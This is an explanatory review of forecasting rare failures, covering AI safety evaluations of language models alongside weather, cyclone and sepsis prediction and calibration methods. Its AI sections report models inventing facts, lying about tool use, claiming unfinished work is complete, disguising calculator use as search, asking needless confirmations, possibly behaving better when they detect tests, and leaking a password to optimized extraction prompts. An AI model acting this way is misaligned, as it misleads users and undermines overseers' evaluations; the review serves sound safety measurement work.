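If 1 in 20,000 queries belongs to a rare group, there is a 94% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will include none of them and a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. The ten highest scores in the test would then all come from ordinary queries. If the rare group has much higher scores, the forecast will be too low, and fitting a different curve to the same scores won't correct it.

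### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum tried to make the model's failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and fitted the line to the test. They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in the deployment, which they call the forecastability loss. Training on this loss alone often made the model more predictable by making it riskier, so they blocked the parts of the training signal that would have raised the risk on a prompt.

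In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a one-word password and instructions never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but 0.3% contained text that a program had optimized to make the model leak it. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, whereas a deployment of 891 usually included a few. For passwords left out of training, the typical error in the forecast for the worst prompt fell from a factor of nearly 60 to about two.

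Training the model directly not to leak the password made it just as safe, but improved the forecasts less and changed its behavior in ordinary conversations far more. Both kinds of training reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the improved forecasts were for leaks that would practically never happen.

The benefit was also much smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose squared forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4 over three runs, compared with about 60 for the small model. In a second experiment, a program had to cross small grids, a few of which were full of traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold and direct training reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected both sets of forecasts on separate data, which raised the reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for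 direct training.

Both experiments used the same kind of rare cases in training and in the final evaluation. A developer who already has examples of a rare failure can train against it directly. The experiments do not show that the method would make an unknown kind of failure predictable.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid extrapolation by testing on a large sample of real use. They pick user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven involve harmful or disallowed content, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The share of replies that show a behavior is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, GPT-5 Thinking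 also checks its replies to users.

These simulated conversations are hard to tell from real ones, which matters because a model may behave better if it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It labeled 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. Those outcomes came from conversations between March 12 and 26.

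The table compares the revised forecasts with the observed rates, per 100,000 replies. The last column is the occurrence ratio, the observed rate divided by the forecast.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
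| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
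| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
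| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were all underestimates, and no forecast overestimated the rate by more than about 50%.

### Were the forecasts better than assuming no change?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts with outcomes, 20 for each of three releases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forty of the forecasts are retrospective, because Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after their release.

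The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviors are over a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the table give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues had registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates better than this "no change" assumption. The second was that, for nine kinds of disallowed content, it would forecast rates better than "challenging prompts", OpenAI's existing test of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They tested both hypotheses with a logarithmic score averaged over the behaviors. The table gives the p-values.

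| Version of the analysis | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made two corrections after they had seen the outcomes. They had entered the GPT-5.2 rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. They had also made an error in the forecasts from challenging prompts. Both corrections favored the methods that the simulation was compared against.

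In the final, corrected analysis, the simulation scored better than "no change" on 11 of the 20 behaviors but worse on average, so this does not support the first hypothesis. It scored better than the challenging prompts on six of nine. That is some evidence for the second hypothesis, but Williams and colleagues do not call it confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

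The average score depended mostly on a few common behaviors. The simulation scored worse on average than "no change", and its poor forecast for invented facts accounted for more than the entire gap. Its good forecast for lying about tools improved its average by nearly as much. Extremism counted about a seventieth as much as invented facts, although its rate rose about fivefold. A developer worried mainly about rare, serious content would need a different average.

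Williams and colleagues also looked at the behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's forecast was closer than "no change" for eight of these 11 behaviors, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Looking only at the larger changes favors the simulation, because it leaves out the cases in which "no change" was nearly right, and nobody can identify those cases beforehand.

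The evidence is stronger that the simulation can predict the direction of a change. Over three releases, the rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

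The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An automated audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption comes from one case, calculator hacking, which is the only new misaligned behavior known from these releases. The audit would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

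### The largest miss

The simulation's least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11.0, about a third of the observed rate.

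A forecast can fail because people's conversations change after the release or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of deployment. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own deployment. Comparing these with its real replies isolates the effect of the conditions, while comparing them with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the change in conversations.

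Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use. If it had reproduced them perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since changed this. Their study includes no later blind forecasts to show how much the change helped.

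Reproducing the conditions is harder when a model works as an agent, because its actions depend on files, websites and other programs that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of these tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated record and asked which was real chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the simulating model got access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Simulated and real rates of misbehavior were also similar for GPT-5.4. This similarity supports the realism of the simulation, but GPT-5.4 was already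 in use, so the comparison doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

### What the forecast record covers

The record covers ordinary use of ChatGPT, excluding business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who did not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It includes only one new reply per conversation. A new feature could attract different users or requests, and then even a perfect simulation of past conversations would give the wrong rate.

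Outside researchers lack access to these conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 older conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts of which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but much weaker evidence than a developer can get from its own data.

All the observed rates depend on the automated grader, and a match between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that the grader is right. If it misses half the cases of harassment both before and after release, the forecast can still match the observed rate exactly. Graders also flag acceptable responses. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate such text, which its rules allow. For dishonest behavior, the grader also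 relies on the model's written reasoning, so it could miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

The method cannot forecast very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has a 90% chance of never appearing in a simulation of a million, yet a service that sends a billion replies would produce it about 100 times. If one such reply were enough to cause a catastrophe, we could infer little about the chance of catastrophe from accurate forecasts of harassment and invented facts. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for that selection. This could extend the method to rarer failures, but not to those that arise only when people use a new ability that no earlier conversation involved.

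## The record of learned forecasts in weather and medicine

The forecasts for language models cover only a few releases. Weather services and hospitals have much longer records of forecasts and outcomes because they use learned models every day and usually find out within days what happened. Learned weather models now outperform physics-based ones on most average scores, and several studies from 2026 examine whether they also do so in dangerous conditions.

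### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. They counted a record whenever a cell of a global grid went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. Those years supplied most of the training data. By this count, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records in many neighboring cells.

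Over all days and land areas, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool when heat records were broken and too warm when cold records were broken, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Over all the data, their biases were small. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

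Another explanation is that these models, like the world models trained by squared error, predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city's July record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 40°C and a 70% chance of reaching 34°C. The mean is 35.8°C, so a perfect model of this type would predict no record, and its forecast would be 4.2°C too low if the temperature reached 40°C. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the temperature both follow normal distributions, the average shortfall of a perfect mean forecast also grows in proportion to how far the outcome is above normal, so a growing shortfall doesn't prove that there is a cap.

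HRES forecasts one possible future instead of an average, so it can reach extreme values. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that HRES has much smaller errors on heat records than the mean of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. A mean forecast therefore does badly on this test even when it comes from a physics-based model.

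Selecting cases by outcome can favor extreme forecasts, so Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both models had predicted a record. HRES still did better. Squared error would normally favor a mean forecast on such cases, so this result is harder to attribute to how the cases were selected, but it covers far fewer events.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which give probabilities. They tested two learned models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. The table gives results for heat records. The occurrence ratios and Brier scores are for forecasts three days ahead, and the range in the third column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

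| Forecast | Occurrence ratio | Records above every ensemble member | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| Physics ensemble after statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% |

The physics ensemble predicted too few records, and a standard statistical correction made it predict too many. Both learned models predicted close to the right frequency, and their predicted severities were also reliable. During the heatwave of July 2022, for example, the temperature in London was higher than any member of the physics ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the learned models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

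The learned models' advantage depends partly on the data used to check them. The table uses the European Centre's operational analysis, on which both learned models were trained. That analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022, while ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799. Only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the learned models were no longer consistently better, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of its ensemble, a far larger share than in the gridded data.

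This is good evidence that learned models need not understate extreme heat, though it comes from a single year. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind or examine cold records, so their results don't show whether probabilistic models also avoid the errors that Zhang and colleagues found in those cases.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Learned models predict the paths of tropical cyclones very well but often predict their winds poorly. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to early September 2026.

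*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, WeatherNext 2 assigned a higher probability density to the storm's actual positions than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of cases. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

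Average scores did not show this weakness. For storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast and another learned model, FourCastNet 3, had nearly the same continuous ranked probability score worldwide. Around the cyclones, GenCast's score was 3–5% better at most lead times, but it underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did at short and intermediate lead times. The score combined seven weather variables over a whole region, so better forecasts of the rest of the storm could outweigh a larger error at its peak.

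The choice of storms makes the bias look worse. Chalumeau and colleagues included only cyclones that eventually reached hurricane strength, and started most forecasts before the storms were that strong. Even a calibrated ensemble would, on average, underpredict these storms' winds, because it would allow for the chance that they never developed. This can't explain why the physics ensemble did better on the same storms. One likely cause of that difference is the training data, since ERA5 understates cyclone intensity, as *TCBench* (2026) notes.

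In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) measured the error for AIFS, the European Centre's learned model, which produces a single forecast on a grid too coarse to represent the core of a cyclone. They also tested AIFS-TC, a correction learned from AIFS's errors on storms from 2016 to 2024. An AI coding agent built the correction in a few hours. The table compares AIFS and AIFS-TC with Google's cyclone model and the official US forecasts for 2025 storms in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Rapid intensification means that the wind strengthens by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day.

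| Forecast of maximum wind | Average size of error, all cases | Bias, all cases | Bias, rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 35.3 knots | −35.3 knots | −71.1 knots |
| AIFS-TC | 11.0 knots | −3.2 knots | −19.5 knots |
| Google's cyclone model | 10.7 knots | −4.5 knots | −23.0 knots |
| Official forecast | 10.7 knots | +0.6 knots | −19.7 knots |

The average error and the bias of AIFS are the same size, so practically all its errors were in the dangerous direction, with forecast winds too low. The official forecasts had almost no overall bias but were about 20 knots too low during rapid intensification, partly because those cases were selected for an unusually fast rise in wind. AIFS was too low by about another 50 knots. That extra error is a fault of the model, and the correction removed nearly all of it.

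### Training a model to get the tail right

All these corrections came after training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tries to improve the forecasts during training. The study used three kinds of model to turn the UK Met Office's ensemble into wind forecasts for 124 stations, three days ahead. One was a simple statistical formula, one a neural network that outputs a distribution of a fixed shape, and one a generative network that produces samples. Ordinary training minimized the average continuous ranked probability score. The new method minimized

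average score + γ × tail penalty

where γ sets how much the tail counts. The penalty concerns wind speeds above 12.5 m/s, which only about one measurement in 40 exceeds. Let O be the occurrence ratio for that threshold, and let z be the value from the severity test for each of the n measurements above it. With the z values sorted from smallest to largest,

tail penalty = (1/n) Σ |O × zᵢ − i/n|

For forecasts with perfect tail calibration, O is 1 and the z values are evenly spaced, so the penalty is close to zero. If the severities are right but strong winds occur five times as often as predicted, the penalty is about 2. If they occur a fifth as often, it is only about 0.4. The penalty is larger for forecasts that understate how often strong winds occur. But errors in frequency and severity can cancel. If strong winds are twice as frequent as predicted but all fall in the lower half of the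 predicted severities, the penalty can be close to zero.

To see how much chance affects training, the researchers trained each kind of network 100 times with the ordinary score. The 100 versions had nearly the same average score and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Among the networks with a fixed shape, some were reasonably well calibrated for strong winds and others were severely miscalibrated. Someone choosing among them by average score could easily pick one that is severely miscalibrated for strong winds.

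The study also tested adding a weighted score for speeds above the threshold. The table shows the changes compared with ordinary training, with γ set to 5.

| Model | Addition to training | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Simple formula | Weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
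| Fixed-shape network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Fixed-shape network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
| Generative network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The 187% increase in overall calibration error looks worse than it is, because the simple formula had little such error to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. On average, the penalty barely improved the fixed-shape networks, because it helped the worst ones but could harm those that were already good.

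The weighted score was the better choice for most purposes in this test, because it gave much of the benefit with little downside. No proper score can guarantee a correct tail, but the test used a moderate threshold with many measurements above it. The results do not show that either method would work for a storm stronger than any in the training data.

### A sepsis alarm in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The software company Epic sells a model that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes an earlier study of admitted patients in which this version caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the standard threshold, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

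In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Sepsis was involved in 3.3% of the visits. Each system had first tuned the model on its own patients. The researchers then found the score cutoff that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in each system.

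| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but it still raised about three to seven false alarms for each correct one. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

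The same score meant different things in different hospitals, and differences in the base rate do not explain this. Sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan than at Emory, yet Michigan needed a much lower threshold to catch the same share of cases. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far more alarms than it expected.

A doctor who read the scores as percentages would overestimate the risk. Every flagged patient at MetroHealth had reached a score of at least 35, but only 20% of them developed sepsis. At the other three sites, the percentage of flagged patients with sepsis was also below the score threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score ranks patients by risk and is not meant as an absolute probability.

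Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model detected 62% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, which means about six false alarms for each correct one. The median warning time was two hours.

The results were much worse when Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores as they appeared over time. Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Only 4% of alarms were correct, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62. When they simulated silencing each patient's alarms for eight hours after the first, the area fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

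The higher figure depends on knowing how each stay ended. For patients with sepsis, that analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score from the whole stay. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, so they had less time to set off a false alarm. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends on the chosen time window.

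### Why rebalanced training inflates risk

When an outcome is rare, developers often rebalance the training data by repeating the harmful cases, discarding most of the harmless ones or giving the harmful ones more weight. This can stop a model from always predicting the common outcome, but it changes what the model's probabilities mean.

Suppose 1% of patients have a complication, and a developer balances the training data by keeping all of these patients but only one in 99 of the others. Among 1,000 similar patients with a true risk of 1%, ten have the complication and 990 do not. The training data keeps ten of each, so the model learns to predict a 50% risk for such patients.

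To undo this, let b be the share of cases with the outcome in real use and t the share in the training data. Then

corrected odds = stated odds × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − t) / t]

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. With b = 1% and t = 50%, the correction divides the odds by 99:

| Stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1% |
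| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |

Dividing the probabilities themselves by 50 would be wrong. It would turn the 99% into about 2%, when the true risk is 50%.

The correction never changes the order of the forecasts, so a developer who checks only discrimination will not notice the inflated risks. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing did not improve the area under the curve of logistic regression models but made them strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome. The overestimation was worse when that outcome was rarer. The study warns that an inflated risk of cancer could lead doctors to send women with ovarian tumors to specialized surgery too readily.

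Results for other kinds of model are more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites later work in which rebalancing seemed to improve discrimination for some machine learning methods but often left them predicting too many events.

The odds correction assumes that the developer selected cases only by outcome and that the model fits the rebalanced data well. It can't restore information from discarded cases, and because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, it can't repair forecasts that are too spread out or too close together. The logistic regression study found that rebalancing also caused errors of this kind. Artificial patients created to rebalance the data may also differ from real patients with the outcome.

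### Opposite errors in the two fields

The worst errors in weather forecasts were underestimates of the danger, while most errors in clinical predictions were overestimates. The difference comes largely from how people built and used the models. A weather model that predicts an average smooths away extremes, and one trained on data that underestimate cyclone strength underestimates it too. Rebalancing makes a rare outcome common in a clinical model's training data, so the model overestimates its probability. Epic's score also overestimates risk when read as a percentage, but the validation studies do not establish that rebalancing is the reason.

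Neither direction is inevitable, as the results for record heat show.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A hurricane warning can save lives, but it does not change the wind speed, so the measured wind is a fair test of the forecast. Patient outcomes are a less fair test of a sepsis alarm, because the alarm is meant to change them.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them would develop it without an alarm. The alarms lead to early treatment, which prevents half of these cases. Only 100 patients develop sepsis, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should be, even though it correctly predicted the rate without alarms. A model that predicted 10% would look perfectly calibrated. If the hospital switched to that model and its staff treated fewer patients as a result, up to 100 more patients could develop sepsis.

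Alarms can also make a model look too accurate. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ dysfunction and staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the false alarm is then counted as correct. Patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated are not counted as sepsis cases.

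Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the second version came into use, and argue that large distortions are therefore unlikely. The stable rates suggest that the net effect was small, but two large distortions could have canceled out. In the example, if alarms prevented 100 cases and added 100 mislabeled ones, the total would still be 200. The hospitals were also already using alarms from the first version, so the earlier rates don't show what happens without alarms.

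The hospitals near Boston ran the model silently during the study, so its scores could not affect treatment there. Doctors still treated patients on their own judgment, and a patient whom the model flagged and a doctor treated in time would count as a false alarm. The results therefore measure the risk under ordinary care rather than the risk without treatment.

A hospital could measure the effect of the alarms by showing them for a random half of the flagged patients and hiding them for the rest. Suppose the model forecast a 20% risk of sepsis for these patients. If 20% of those with hidden alarms developed sepsis but only 10% of the others did, the forecast would be right for care without alarms, and the alarms would be preventing half the cases. The diagnoses would have to come from doctors who could not see the scores, so that the alarms did not influence who was counted as having sepsis.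 Hiding alarms is hard to justify once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals needed the alarms for patient care.

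## Correcting predicted failure probabilities after training

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the odds correction for rebalanced training data works for models trained on fewer harmless cases but not for models trained on artificial harmful ones. A developer can instead learn a correction from real cases held out of training. If those cases include enough failures, the developer can use them either to adjust the probabilities or to choose a safer threshold for acting on the probabilities.

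### Rescaling the probabilities

Rescaling replaces each stated probability p with a corrected probability q that depends only on p. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a number T:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = (1/T) × ln[p / (1 − p)]

If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%, and if it is below 1, every probability moves away from 50%. The developer picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on the held-out cases. Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

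ln[q / (1 − q)] = a × ln[p / (1 − p)] + b

Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that never goes down as p rises.

These methods can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), temperature scaling reduced one small language model's binned calibration error from 0.189 to 0.037 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Another model wrote out its probabilities as text and used only a few different values. On a similar test, temperature scaling raised this model's error from 0.093 to 0.144, whereas logistic scaling reduced it to 0.007.

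Temperature scaling would barely help the optimistic model of the delivery robot, which predicts a 3% chance of a fall on icy trips instead of 30%. With unlimited data, the best T is about 1.14, which raises the icy forecast only to 4.5% and more than doubles the ordinary one, from a correct 0.1% to 0.23%. The 99,000 ordinary trips keep T close to 1 because their forecasts are already correct. Logistic scaling could correct both forecasts exactly, with a = 1.77 and b = 5.29. But if the model had also predicted 0.1% for some of the icy trips, no rescaling could separate those from the ordinary trips.

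*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found the same problem in models that detect toxic comments. The best T was 1.0 for all three models, so temperature scaling changed nothing. Yet two of the models assigned a toxicity probability above 99% to between 1.5% and 4.3% of harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as Muslims.

More flexible methods can fix more kinds of error, but they need more data. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that isotonic regression varies more when the calibration set is small. Rare failures make this worse. If a set of 10,000 cases contains ten failures, isotonic regression assigns a failure probability of exactly zero to every case that scored below the lowest-scoring failure.

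### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao and colleagues tested rescaling on their camera-based predictors, both direct and composite. A composite predictor has an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a forecaster that predicts these numbers for later frames, and an evaluator that estimates whether the predicted scene is safe. The tasks were a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. They tried seven rescaling methods on held-out data and kept the one with the smallest calibration error.

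Rescaling reduced the binned calibration error in 71 of 72 combinations of predictor, task and forecast length. The table shows the results for a direct image classifier.

| Task | Frames ahead | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Simulated racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Physical car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Physical car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

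The distant future remained hard to predict. At 180 frames ahead, the direct classifier labeled 54% of the unsafe racing-car situations as safe, and the four composite versions labeled 34–36% of them as safe. Rescaling can't fix this, because it adds no information about which situations are dangerous.

Another weakness of composite predictors is that the evaluator learns from real images but has to judge distorted predictions. For the racing car, it mistook 0.4% of unsafe real images for safe ones, but 53% of unsafe images in a set of badly distorted predictions. Mao and colleagues adjusted the evaluator on each new image until it gave more consistent and confident answers for rotated, shifted and otherwise altered copies. This reduced the 53% to 7% without new safety labels. They measured only its classifications, though, and pushing a model towards confident answers could harm its calibration.

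Mao and colleagues also calculated a margin of error for the probabilities. They divided the forecasts into groups, drew many random samples from each group, and measured the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each sample. They set the margin so that about 95% of these gaps fell below it. On test data, the margins held 96–99% of the time. The margins averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the physical car. These margins are too wide for rare failures, since a forecast of 1% with a margin of 9 points is compatible with a true rate of 10%. They also apply to the average of a group, not to each situation in it.

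### Setting a threshold from known failures

A safety filter that only accepts or refuses plans can work with badly calibrated probabilities if its threshold is right. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from held-out cases so that a chosen error rate is bounded. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it to limit the share of dangerous situations that a warning system misses. To accept at most a fraction α of unsafe plans, a developer can proceed as follows:

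1. Collect n unsafe cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Record the model's failure probability for each one.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate α(n + 1) and round it down to a whole number k.
5. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and accept a new plan only if its score is below it.

Suppose the new case is unsafe and comes from the same source as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest k places. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Statisticians call the assumption behind this argument exchangeability.

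If k is zero, there is no score to use as the threshold, so n must be at least 1/α − 1:

| Highest acceptable share of unsafe plans accepted (α) | Unsafe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 8 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

With fewer than 999 unsafe cases, the method can guarantee an α of 0.1% only by rejecting every plan. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single failure to which the model assigned a near-zero probability would make the filter reject nearly every plan. If a robot fails once in 10,000 runs, collecting 999 failures takes about ten million runs.

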